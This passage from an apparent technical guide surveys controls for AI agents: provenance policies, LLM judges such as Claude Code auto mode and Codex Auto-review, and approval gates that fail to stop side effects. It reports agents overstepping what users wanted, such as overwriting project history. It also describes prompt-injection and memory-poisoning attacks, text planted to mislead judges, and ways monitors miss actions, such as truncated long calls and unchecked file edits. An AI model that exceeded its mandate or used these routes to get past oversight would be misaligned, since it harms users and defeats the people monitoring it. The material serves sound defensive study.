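The last column excludes attacks in which FORGE refused every harmful call. AgentDojo counts these attacks as successes in one Slack task, and including them raises the rates for the two FORGE policies to 0.6% and 0.9%.

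The information-flow policy, which comes from an earlier system called FIDES, refuses any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted content. After reading a supplier's document, the finance assistant couldn't even send an email to an address the employee had typed in. These refusals explain why the agent completed so few tasks.

The provenance policy is more precise because it checks where individual arguments came from. Even after reading untrusted text, the agent can send an email if the recipient's address appears in the user's request or a trusted record. The policy also checks that the user asked for that kind of action. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE itself finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice.

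This precision nearly doubled the number of completed tasks without noticeably weakening security. But the agent still completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks than it did with the repeated request alone. When a model chose the permitted tools, the loss was only about half as large, but more attacks succeeded. A company might accept that trade-off for an assistant that only drafts documents, but probably not for one that pays invoices.

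The 0.2% is 10 of 4,745 attacks. In all 10, the agent recommended an attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE didn't check because it involved no tool call. In the tests without the repeated request, three attacks also led to hotel bookings. The user had given a maximum price and asked for the highest-rated hotel, but the policy didn't check either condition.

These results may not hold against a determined attacker, because Palumbo and colleagues used one of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks rather than one designed to defeat FORGE.

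Refusing calls can sometimes help agents complete more tasks. In tests on airline customer-service work, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one model fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. FORGE refused calls that broke the airline's rules and explained why, so the agents could correct themselves. It took a median of less than a millisecond to judge a call, so most of the delay comes from what the agent does after a refusal.

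### Memory that lasts between sessions

A monitor that starts a new event graph each session can miss an attack that uses the agent's long-term memory. Suppose the finance assistant reads a supplier's document on Monday and saves a note with a false address for the supplier's accounts department. On Thursday, an employee asks it to send the supplier a confidential statement, and the assistant takes the address from its note. Thursday's graph doesn't include the supplier's document, so the address appears to be the company's own information.

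*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a similar attack on OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs continuously. An attacker emails a tip about a "daily health-check" that contains a web address, and the agent saves a summary. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check. The agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address, and the job keeps running without the agent. In a small test of the final step, a model received the saved note with a security warning and still proposed a job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. The test used one scenario and an unnamed model, so the exact rate means little, but the warning didn't reliably stop the model.

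The proposed remedy is to save source labels with each memory entry and restore them when the agent reads it. Rewording an entry doesn't remove its labels, because the model's own text inherits the sources of everything in its context. The monitor treats an entry with no recorded source as untrusted. A consequential action can run only if all its sources are trusted or the owner has approved that exact action through a separate, secure channel.

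The working code covers five of the ten points where the design needs a check. In its tests, it blocks the attacker's scheduled job and allows one that came only from the owner. Maloyan and Namiot haven't yet measured how the defence performs in use or how many ordinary tasks it interrupts. It could interrupt many, because after one untrusted note, every later consequential action in the session would require approval. The information-flow policy on AgentDojo had the same weakness.

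Palumbo and colleagues took a different approach to memory in OpenClaw by dividing one agent into four, each with its own memory. The agents can exchange information only through a tool that FORGE checks. This can stop a private health detail from reaching the user's manager, but it doesn't solve the false address problem, because the same agent saves the note and later reads it.

### Writing the rules and finding mistakes

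People who know a company's payment policy may not know Datalog, but a language model could translate the written policy into rules for them. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on the airline's customer-service policy. A model divided the text into numbered requirements and wrote at least one rule for each. It then translated each rule back into English, without access to the original text, for comparison with the original. It revised the rules until they produced the same verdicts on recorded runs as a language model given the written policy.

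All five policies produced this way passed that last check. In a new test of three tasks, each attempted five times, two policies matched the handwritten policy's perfect score, while the worst completed 10 of 15 attempts. Seven of the eight failures across the five policies came from one task, in which the customer was entitled to cancel a booking. The written policy required an approved reason only for cancellations under travel insurance, but the faulty rules required a reason for every cancellation or required the customer's latest message to confirm it.

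The recorded runs contained three attempted cancellations, and a correct rule would refuse all three. A rule that banned every cancellation would also have passed. Testing a rule on `pay_invoice` therefore requires examples of payments that should go through as well as payments that shouldn't. The same model wrote the rules and checked the verdicts, so it could make the same mistake in both steps, and the check would miss it.

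Some mistakes in rules produce no error. If a rule looks for a field called `recipient` but the email tool calls it `to`, the rule may never apply. Replaying recorded calls and listing the rules that never matched is a quick way to find such mistakes. Software can also check a Datalog policy for contradictions and redundant rules before anyone installs it, though it can't find every problem in rules that refer to themselves.

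Handwritten policies need the same checks. Palumbo and colleagues' handwritten airline policy accepts a customer's confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation and doesn't tie it to a particular booking, so a "yes" to changing one flight could count as consent to cancel another. The airline's written instructions also allow only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog policy has no rule for this, and agents broke the instruction in 34% of the turns in which they called a tool. Matching every written requirement to a rule, as the translation process does, would have exposed the omission.

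## Language models that judge a call

Fixed rules can't enforce every policy, because some depend on what a text means. A text filter can miss a paraphrase of the payroll file, and a fixed rule can't determine whether "sort out the supplier's bill" was a request to pay it. In these cases, a developer can add a judge, a language model that rates or approves another model's actions.

### What a judge receives and returns

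When the agent proposes a call, the monitor holds it and sends the judge a prompt. For an email from the finance assistant, the prompt might contain:

- the task, which was to summarise a supplier's document
- the proposed `send_email` call, with its recipient and body
- earlier steps, such as the `read_file` call for the document
- the policy, in plain English or as a list of questions

Some judges return a single word, allow or block. Others write out their reasoning and then give a score. Decision models, which vendors began to offer in September 2026, return a probability for each question without generating any text. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 decision models on synthetic tool calls. Each request contained one call and 27 questions, such as whether the call permanently deletes data.

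Ordinary code then compares the judge's score s, its estimate of how likely the call is to break a rule, with a threshold θ. The monitor refuses the call when s ≥ θ. Beno fixed θ at 0.5 before the tests. A lower threshold catches more harmful calls but also stops more harmless ones, so `pay_invoice` might have a lower threshold than `read_file`. A company can also set two thresholds and hold a call for a person to review when the score falls between them.

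Beno didn't establish that the probabilities match real frequencies, so a score of 0.5 may not mean that half of such calls are harmful. A company therefore has to choose its threshold by trying several on its own agent's calls. No threshold helps when a judge is confidently wrong. *Parallax* (2026) reports tests of a security system of the same name, whose strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A classifier trained on the text of prompt injections caused 14 of these errors by labelling ordinary file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as injections with a confidence of 1.00.

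The code also needs a rule for answers it can't read. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked judges for JSON verdicts on recorded agent runs and allowed two retries per answer. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, 55 of 300 cases were still unusable. For `pay_invoice`, an unreadable answer should count as a refusal.

The judge also needs the whole call. When Beno cut long calls to their first 16 KiB, the share of violations caught fell by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of 21 models. The size of the drop is uncertain because only 20 calls were long enough to test. Still, an attacker could benefit from putting the harmful part at the end of a long call.

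### AgentMonitor on AutoGPT

AgentMonitor was an early judge for an existing framework. Naihin and colleagues placed it before AutoGPT's web and file actions in 2023, while ordinary code let all other outputs through unchecked. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which later models have long surpassed, so its accuracy is mainly of historical interest.

Naihin and colleagues started with 1,965 outputs from 422 attempts at 29 tasks, which ranged from fixing a typo in a Python program to building an interactive web page. They inspected 100 outputs at random, found one that was off-task and none that was unsafe, and labelled the whole set acceptable. They then wrote 57 bad outputs by hand, 30 unsafe and 27 off-task. One of these sent the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers, to a website. They replaced 30% of the original outputs with random picks from the 57, tuned the monitor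 on 30% of the attempts, and tested it on the rest.

Naihin and colleagues prompted the judge to give reasons, followed by a safety score from 0 to 100. Scores from 50 to 75 meant that the judge was unsure. They first stopped the agent at scores below 75, then found that a threshold of 68 worked best on the tuning data. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the agent is told to read `instructions.txt` but opens `instructions_2.txt`, which scores 72.6. A threshold of 75 would stop that action, while 68 lets it through.

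On the test data, AgentMonitor flagged 98.3% of the bad outputs (its recall), and 82.1% of the outputs it flagged were bad (its precision). Naihin and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall.

| Component removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 98.3% | 89.4% |
| The agent's previous response | 77.4% | 98.6% | 86.8% |
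| The prompt that the agent had received | 80.8% | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| The contents of a Python file about to run | 82.1% | 98.3% | 89.4% |
| An explanation of what an AI agent is | 81.8% | 99.3% | 89.7% |
| An automatic zero for unlisted files and web addresses | 82.6% | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| An overview of the task | 82.8% | 98.6% | 90.0% |
| Advice to ignore harmless errors and give doubtful actions a middling score | 83.4% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
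| Four categories of action, each with a range of scores | 85.1% | 98.6% | 91.3% |
| Four worked examples | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.2% |

Of the prompt's parts, the previous response helped most, probably because the task alone often didn't make clear which steps belonged to it. Removing the worked examples raised precision but also raised the share of bad outputs that the judge missed from 1.7% to 6.6%. Much of the prompt didn't help, since six of the nine removals improved the F1 score. Naihin and colleagues had already dropped an instruction to strictly follow a list of permitted files and addresses, because the judge did better without it during tuning.

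The test was probably too easy. Replacing 30% of 1,965 outputs takes about 590 replacements, so each of the 57 handwritten bad outputs appeared about ten times. Naihin and colleagues split the data by attempt, so the same bad outputs were probably in both the tuning and the test data. A random replacement could also come from an unrelated task, which would make it easy to spot.

### When unsafe actions are rare

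In the AgentMonitor test, 30% of the outputs were bad. A working agent should do far better than that, and the rarer unsafe actions are, the larger the share of false alarms. If p is the share of actions that are unsafe, r is the judge's recall, and f is the share of acceptable actions it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Naihin and colleagues don't report f, but we can calculate it. Out of 1,000 test outputs, 300 would be bad and 700 acceptable. With a recall of 98.3%, the judge flags 295 of the bad ones. These make up 82.1% of all flags, so there are about 359 flags, 64 of them on acceptable outputs. Dividing 64 by 700 gives an f of about 9%. These counts also give an accuracy of 93.1%, which matches the published figure.

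Suppose that only one action in 1,000 is unsafe, counting actions that are merely off-task. Out of 100,000 actions, the judge would flag 98 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 9,200 of the 99,900 acceptable ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The rate of one in 1,000 is invented for illustration. The calculation also assumes that exactly 30% of the test outputs were bad and that the judge's error rates would stay the same with a different mix of actions.

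Better recall would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because the judge already catches nearly every unsafe call. Reducing the false positive rate f from 9% to 0.4% would raise that share from 1% to about 20%.

Newer tests have the same problem. *StepShield* (2026) reports a judge that caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs and flagged 5.6% of the others. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of the total, so about 60% of the judge's alarms were real. If only one run in 1,000 were rogue, less than 2% of its alarms would be real at the same detection and false-alarm rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen. It sets a lenient standard for a base rate of 8%, under which a monitor must catch at least three quarters of the bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms must be real. No tested model met both conditions.

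*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines how detectors perform when attacks are rarer. One monitor flagged 84.7% of attacked runs, but also 22.1% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs were attacked, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. The result also depends on which harmless runs the test includes, because several detectors raised more false alarms on those that resembled attacks.

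### Automatic approval in coding agents

Coding agents provide the most data on judges in daily use. They have often asked the user to approve each command by default, and developers wanted fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a retrofit at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. An engineer there wrote a hook for Claude Code that sent each pending action to a small model. The hook approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack.

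Anthropic later built a judge into Claude Code as "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge works in two stages. The first stage answers with a single word and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the second stage receives the same information but reasons before answering.

The second stage removes most false alarms but increases misses. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real calls in which Claude had exceeded what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data.

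The 17% is about nine calls out of 52. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% (95% confidence interval). If one call in 1,000 were unsafe and both published rates held, about 17% of auto mode's alarms would be real, compared with 1% of AgentMonitor's. The difference comes almost entirely from auto mode's lower false-alarm rate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. A user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without realising that Claude would overwrite the project's history. When the judge does block a call, Claude receives the reason and can try another way, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user.

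OpenAI's Codex has a similar judge called Auto-review, but it only checks calls that would leave the agent's sandbox, a restricted environment on the user's computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. It refused seven, and Codex found a safer alternative for four of them and asked the user about the other three.

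On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injection fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely interrupts people, but not that it is accurate, since users sometimes approve harmful calls.

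By August 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the judge, and the judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both the cases shared with Anthropic and those it hadn't seen.

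Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the judge had almost nothing to stop. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative about judges. Auto-review cut successful attacks by roughly 70%, from 19.03% of attempts to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so its current rate may differ. Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about prompt injection, welcomed Anthropic's result but wanted more independent confirmation.

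### Independent tests of auto mode

Independent researchers got much worse results with deliberately difficult cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. For example, a request to clean up old files might not specify which ones. Its auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope.

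Part of the problem was that the judge didn't receive every action. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project without a check by the judge, because developers can usually reverse such edits. These edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When a command-line tool wasn't available, Claude often edited a file to get the same effect, so the judge never checked the action.

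The judge also did badly on the 160 actions it did receive, missing 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. Because it blocked about 30% of both, its verdicts on these tasks were almost useless for telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous requests. But a company whose employees give vague instructions should expect results between these and Anthropic's.

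*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call in the test that the user's own message had asked for. That is reasonable for a developer who owns the project, but an employee in a finance department may ask for a payment that company policy forbids, and a judge that treats the request as permission won't stop it. Auto mode does have hard denials that apply even when the user asks for the call, and companies can add their own.

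### Text that misleads the judge

The hidden instruction that misleads the agent can also mislead a judge that reads the supplier's document. An attacker could add text aimed at the judge, such as a claim that the finance department has approved a new bank account. Letting the judge read the agent's own text is risky too, because a hijacked model may produce a persuasive explanation of why the payment is legitimate.

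Anthropic therefore removes tool results and Claude's own messages from the conversation, so the judge receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. These are still enough to show that an employee asked for a summary and not an email. A separate check scans tool results for hidden instructions and adds a warning for the agent.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. The judge was worse at catching overeager actions when it was also given Claude's messages and the tool results. It had the fewest misses when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

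If tool results are hidden, the judge can't check where a value came from. For example, when an employee asks the finance assistant to pay an invoice, the bank account number comes from the supplier's document. The judge can't check whether the assistant copied the number correctly, invented it or took it from a hidden instruction. Comparing the number with a fixed list of suppliers' accounts is a better check.

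Hiding the results from the judge also doesn't keep out all of an attacker's text, because the agent can copy it into a call. If the assistant pastes part of the supplier's document into an email, the judge will read it in the body. Sub-agents create another route, because inside a sub-agent the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. A task from a hijacked main agent then looks authorised, so auto mode also runs the judge when the main agent delegates a task.

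By contrast, OpenAI says that Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, receives relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where an account number came from, but it also reads any instruction hidden in the document. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, though they don't identify tool outputs as the cause.

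Sometimes the call itself is misleading. In one case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running `./tool`. Auto mode allowed the command, but the compiled program also overwrote a source file. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running commands in a sandbox first and showing the judge a short report of what changed. The report made the overwritten file obvious, and median approval time was 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. This works for changes to files and databases that the sandbox can reproduce, but an email or a payment can't be tested safely unless the developer builds a simulated version of the tool.

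### Verdicts that vary

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise random variation. Weng and colleagues sent judge models the same prompt three times and compared the verdicts in pairs. The verdicts differed in 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

They also rewrote the safety policy without changing its meaning, which three human annotators confirmed. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge called the run unsafe, but called it safe once the exception came first, even though the exception had nothing to do with the case. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts.

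GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge in the study, did no worse with the rewritten policies than with identical ones, but its verdicts varied on 6.3% of identical pairs. Switching models can make a larger difference, since pairs of judges agreed on only 63% to 88% of cases. A company should rerun its tests whenever it edits the policy or changes the model.

Variation also makes retries risky. Suppose a judge wrongly allows a forbidden payment one time in 20, and each attempt is independent. An agent that tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting the payment through, compared with 14% if the monitor ends the run after three refusals. The monitor can also store each refusal and apply it to identical calls without running the judge again.

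More precise policies can also reduce errors. In Beno's tests, a model called Jev 1.14 was first given a one-sentence definition of each rule. It caught 89.3% of violations but interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions, because a few false alarms per rule add up over 23 rules. With examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, it caught 98.2% and interrupted only 12. An example for a rule against permanent deletion might be that moving a file to the trash doesn't count.

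The improvement also held on new scenarios, where Jev caught 95.6% of violations and interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions. Beno's employer, Agent Approve, is developing a product that uses such models. Language models also wrote and labelled the test cases, so real calls may be harder to judge.

### Fixed rules first, then a trial without blocking

A judge works best after fixed rules have handled the clear cases. For the finance assistant, ordinary code can refuse payments to unlisted accounts, and the judge decides only whether a permitted payment matches the employee's request. Nothing the judge reads can cause it to approve a call that a rule has already refused. Anthropic uses this order in Claude Code, where rules that deny a call or require a person's approval run before the judge.

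Rules that allow calls need more care, because they can keep dangerous calls from reaching the judge. Many Claude Code users had approved all commands that start Python, which lets the agent run almost anything. Auto mode does not apply such broad permissions. It still has a rule that allows edits inside the project, and this rule caused the gap that Ji and colleagues measured.

Developers should first run a new judge in a trial where it blocks nothing, as in Google's dry-run mode. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which presents tests for agents written in Java, recommends such an advisory stage for a judge that checks agents' answers. During the trial, developers should keep the fixed checks running and measure delays, cost, timeouts, invalid answers and how often the judge agrees with people.

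A trial gives a good estimate of false alarms but a poor one of misses. If one call in 1,000 is unsafe, 10,000 recorded calls will contain only about ten unsafe ones. Even if the judge caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Someone would also have to check the thousands of calls the judge approved to find any it missed. Developers should therefore add unsafe calls to the test, including some with hidden instructions and some that an employee has explicitly requested.

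## Approval, cancellation and timeouts

When neither a rule nor a judge can settle whether a call should run, the monitor can hold the call at an approval gate until a person decides. People can also cancel a run that has gone wrong or set a deadline for it to stop. These controls are only useful if no side effects happen after the stop, and many frameworks don't guarantee that.

### LangChain's approval middleware

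LangChain supplies an approval gate called `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware`. For the finance assistant, a developer might configure it like this:

```python
from langchain.agents import create_agent
from langchain.agents.middleware import HumanInTheLoopMiddleware
from langgraph.checkpoint.memory import InMemorySaver

def outside_company(request):
    recipient = str(request.tool_call["args"].get("to", ""))
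    return not INTERNAL.fullmatch(recipient)   # True: ask a person

agent = create_agent(
    model="gpt-5.4",
    tools=[read_file, send_email, pay_invoice],
    middleware=[
        HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
            interrupt_on={
                "read_file": False,
                "send_email": {
                    "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"],
                    "when": outside_company,
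                },
                "pay_invoice": {"allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"]},
            },
        ),
    ],
    checkpointer=InMemorySaver(),              # for tests only
)
```

The `interrupt_on` mapping sets the approval policy for each tool. `True` requires approval for every call, `False` lets every call run, and a dictionary can limit the reviewer's options or add a condition. The middleware pauses only for tools in the mapping, so a new payment tool will run without a pause if the developer forgets to list it.

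The `when` function returns true if a call needs approval. The sample conditions in LangChain's guide are too loose to copy. One lets the agent write without approval to any path that starts with `/workspace/`, even one that leads outside that folder. Another does the same for any database query that starts with `SELECT`, but some databases accept several commands in one query, so a deletion could follow the `SELECT`.

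When a call needs approval, the middleware raises an interrupt, which stops the run and gives the application the pending call to show to a reviewer. A component called a checkpointer saves the agent's state under a thread ID. `InMemorySaver` loses that state when the program exits, so an agent in production needs a checkpointer that writes to a database. According to LangChain's *interrupt*, a saved run can resume months later or on another machine. By then, someone may have paid the invoice another way, so `pay_invoice` should check that the money is still due.

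The reviewer can approve the call, edit it, reject it with a reason, or respond in place of the tool. The finance example allows only approval and rejection, partly because the model would receive a response as a successful payment. To resume, the application runs the agent again with the same thread ID and the decision:

```python
from langgraph.types import Command

agent.invoke(
    Command(resume={"decisions": [{
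        "type": "reject",
        "message": "Nobody paid this invoice. Do not retry.",
    }]}),
    config={"configurable": {"thread_id": "invoice-417"}},
    version="v2",
)
```

This command does not identify the reviewer, so the application has to check who is answering. Otherwise, the employee who requested a payment might be able to approve it.

The middleware also runs the `when` function again when the agent resumes. If the function now returns false, the tool runs and the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the condition requires approval for payments to suppliers that aren't on the company's list. A reviewer rejects a payment, but a colleague has added the supplier to the list in the meantime. The assistant then makes the rejected payment. The condition should therefore depend only on the call itself, as `outside_company` does.

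### Batched and per-call modes

One reply from the model can contain several tool calls that need approval. In batched mode, the default, the middleware pauses once, after the model replies and before any tool runs. The application receives a list of the calls and returns a list of decisions in the same order. In per-call mode, which requires version 1.4.6 of LangChain's Python package, each call pauses separately as it starts, and the application answers each one by its ID.

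LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major version. Its guide describes several differences that favour it:

- **Matching answers to calls.** If a review screen sorted payments by amount and returned the answers in that order, batched mode would apply them to the wrong payments. IDs prevent this.
- **Correcting mistakes.** LangGraph checks each per-call answer before saving it, so a reviewer who leaves out a required field can try again. An edit also can't switch to a different tool, as it can in batched mode.
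- **Speed.** When LangChain added the middleware, its developers noted that one shared interrupt also delays tools that need no approval. In per-call mode, these tools run immediately.

Per-call mode is faster, but it gives the employee less chance to cancel. Suppose the company requires approval for outside emails but not for small payments, and the model proposes one of each. In per-call mode, the payment goes out while the employee is still reading the email, whereas in batched mode the employee could still cancel the whole run before any money moves. But the approval request lists only the email, so the application would have to show the payment as well. According to one line in LangChain's JavaScript reference, approved-by-default tools run "immediately without interruption", which seems to conflict with this description of batched mode. A developer can check the actual behavior with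 a harmless test tool.

Per-call mode can also run a tool twice. If the application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers may run while their requests still appear to be pending. An employee who approved a payment but submitted an invalid edit to an email might then approve the payment again, and the assistant would pay twice. LangChain advises developers to validate the answers before sending them together, or to send them one at a time.

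The position of the approval middleware also matters more in this mode. It has to come before any retry middleware, or the reviewer will get a new request on each retry. Anything listed before the approval middleware runs again when the run resumes, so a spending counter there could count one payment twice.

The JavaScript version has the same two modes, but according to LangChain, it validates edited arguments before the tool runs only if the tool defines them with version 4 of Zod, a validation library. Other tools have to check the arguments themselves when they run.

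### What happens after a stop

*Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint by Khan, tested whether a pause, rejection, cancellation or timeout prevents side effects. The tests covered LangGraph's Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows (an event-driven framework), Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

The basic tests used no language model. Each ran a very small program whose tool wrote to a log at its commit point, so the log showed whether the action happened after the stop. Khan decided what would count as a failure before running each test. For LangGraph, the tests used hand-built graphs and the underlying `interrupt` function, not LangChain's approval middleware, so the results don't directly apply to an agent in batched mode.

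The most serious failure involves actions that run in parallel. Suppose `send_email` and `pay_invoice` are on separate branches of a graph, and the email branch pauses for approval. The payment still goes through while the employee is reading the email, and rejecting the email doesn't reverse it. Khan calls this a sibling leak. It occurred in every framework tested that can pause before an action. CrewAI collects feedback only after a tool has run, so it couldn't be tested for this failure.

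In the failing tests, the action finished before the framework returned control to the application, so even a faster reviewer could not have rejected it in time.

Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate. All 577 side effects scheduled in parallel with the gate, in the same step, happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for a later step happened during the pause, nor did any of the 363 that came after the gate on its own branch. A payment therefore waits for approval if it has its own gate in front of it, but the email's gate does not hold a payment scheduled in the same step.

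Resuming a run can also repeat an action. LangGraph restarts a paused node from the beginning. If a node pays an invoice and then asks for approval to email the receipt, approving the email pays the invoice again. LangChain's *add human in the loop* documents this behaviour and recommends putting the interrupt at the start of a node or in its own node. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK record completed work, and they didn't repeat the action in Khan's tests.

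Whether cancelling a run stops a tool depends on how the tool runs. Python frameworks often run ordinary, synchronous functions on a separate worker thread. If an employee cancels while `pay_invoice` is running, the framework reports that the run has stopped, but the thread continues and makes the payment. Asynchronous Python tools stopped correctly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph's JavaScript version, even asynchronous tools continued, because JavaScript can't interrupt them from outside.

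Timeouts fail in a similar way. The employee might receive a timeout message, assume the payment failed and pay the supplier by hand, moments before the original payment completes. CrewAI instead kept the application waiting past the deadline, let the action finish, and only then reported a timeout. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoided the problem by rejecting timeouts on synchronous tools.

Khan's results for each framework were:

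| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Resuming repeats an action | Action completes after cancellation | Action completes after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | On a worker thread | Yes, with a deadline set by the application |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | On a worker thread | No |
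| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | On a worker thread | Yes, with a deadline set by the application |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | On a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | No result | On a worker thread | Yes, before CrewAI reports the timeout |

Switching to a more robust engine fixes only part of this. Temporal records each completed step so that a program can recover after a crash. In Khan's tests it never repeated a completed action, but a parallel action still ran during an approval pause, and some tools finished after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal doesn't promise to prevent either problem. The approval workflow in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* puts the risky action after the wait and cancels it if the reviewer refuses or doesn't answer in time. This arrangement also worked in the random LangGraph workflows.

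### How often models trigger the leak

A payment can run while an email is paused only if the agent makes more than one call at a time. Khan therefore measured how often models combine a consequential call, such as a transfer or a deletion, with a harmless lookup in the same reply. Khan wrote ten tasks for this test, and each model attempted each task 100 times.

GPT-4o combined the calls in 14% of the runs in which it made the consequential call. The rate was 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. DeepSeek V4-flash never combined them in 975 runs. The task mattered more than the model. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75% of attempts at a clean-up task and 0% of attempts at a transfer task, while Claude's rates were 0% and 34%.

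Llama's rate also depended on how requests reached the model. It was close to zero through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, but reached 8% through another provider. Over OpenRouter, Llama also never combined two harmless lookups, so the low rate wasn't a sign of caution. A company should measure this rate through the provider it uses.

Khan next connected four models to a working LangGraph program, using the three tasks most likely to cause the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the consequential action happened during the approval pause:

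| Model | Leaks in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 |

Every reply that combined the calls led to a leak, because Khan's program always put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. The models determined only whether the calls came in the same reply. The 215 leaks confirm that the failure happens with real models, but not how often it would happen in an agent whose payment tool has its own gate. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex Workflows, with 121 leaks in 300 runs, and on LangGraph's JavaScript version, with 143.

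In more realistic tasks, the models mostly made one change at a time. Khan recorded 431 replies with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service. The models often looked up several things at once, but none of the 71 replies that contained a consequential call also contained a lookup. Claude never made two changes in one reply, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 replies with a consequential call.

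That habit offers limited protection because it depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each called for two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs aren't unusual. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. An employee who asks the finance assistant to pay a supplier and email the receipt is also asking for two changes.

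An attacker can also cause the combination deliberately. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and ran each of four models 100 times. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven times and Gemini 3.5 Flash never. All 121 refunds went through during the pause.

### Independent reports and fixes

*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by one independent researcher, Khan, who designed both the tests and the proposed repair. Khan repeated the tests in at least three environments and got the same results, but that is weaker evidence than a replication by someone else. The tests are short, so a company can repeat them on its own version of a framework.

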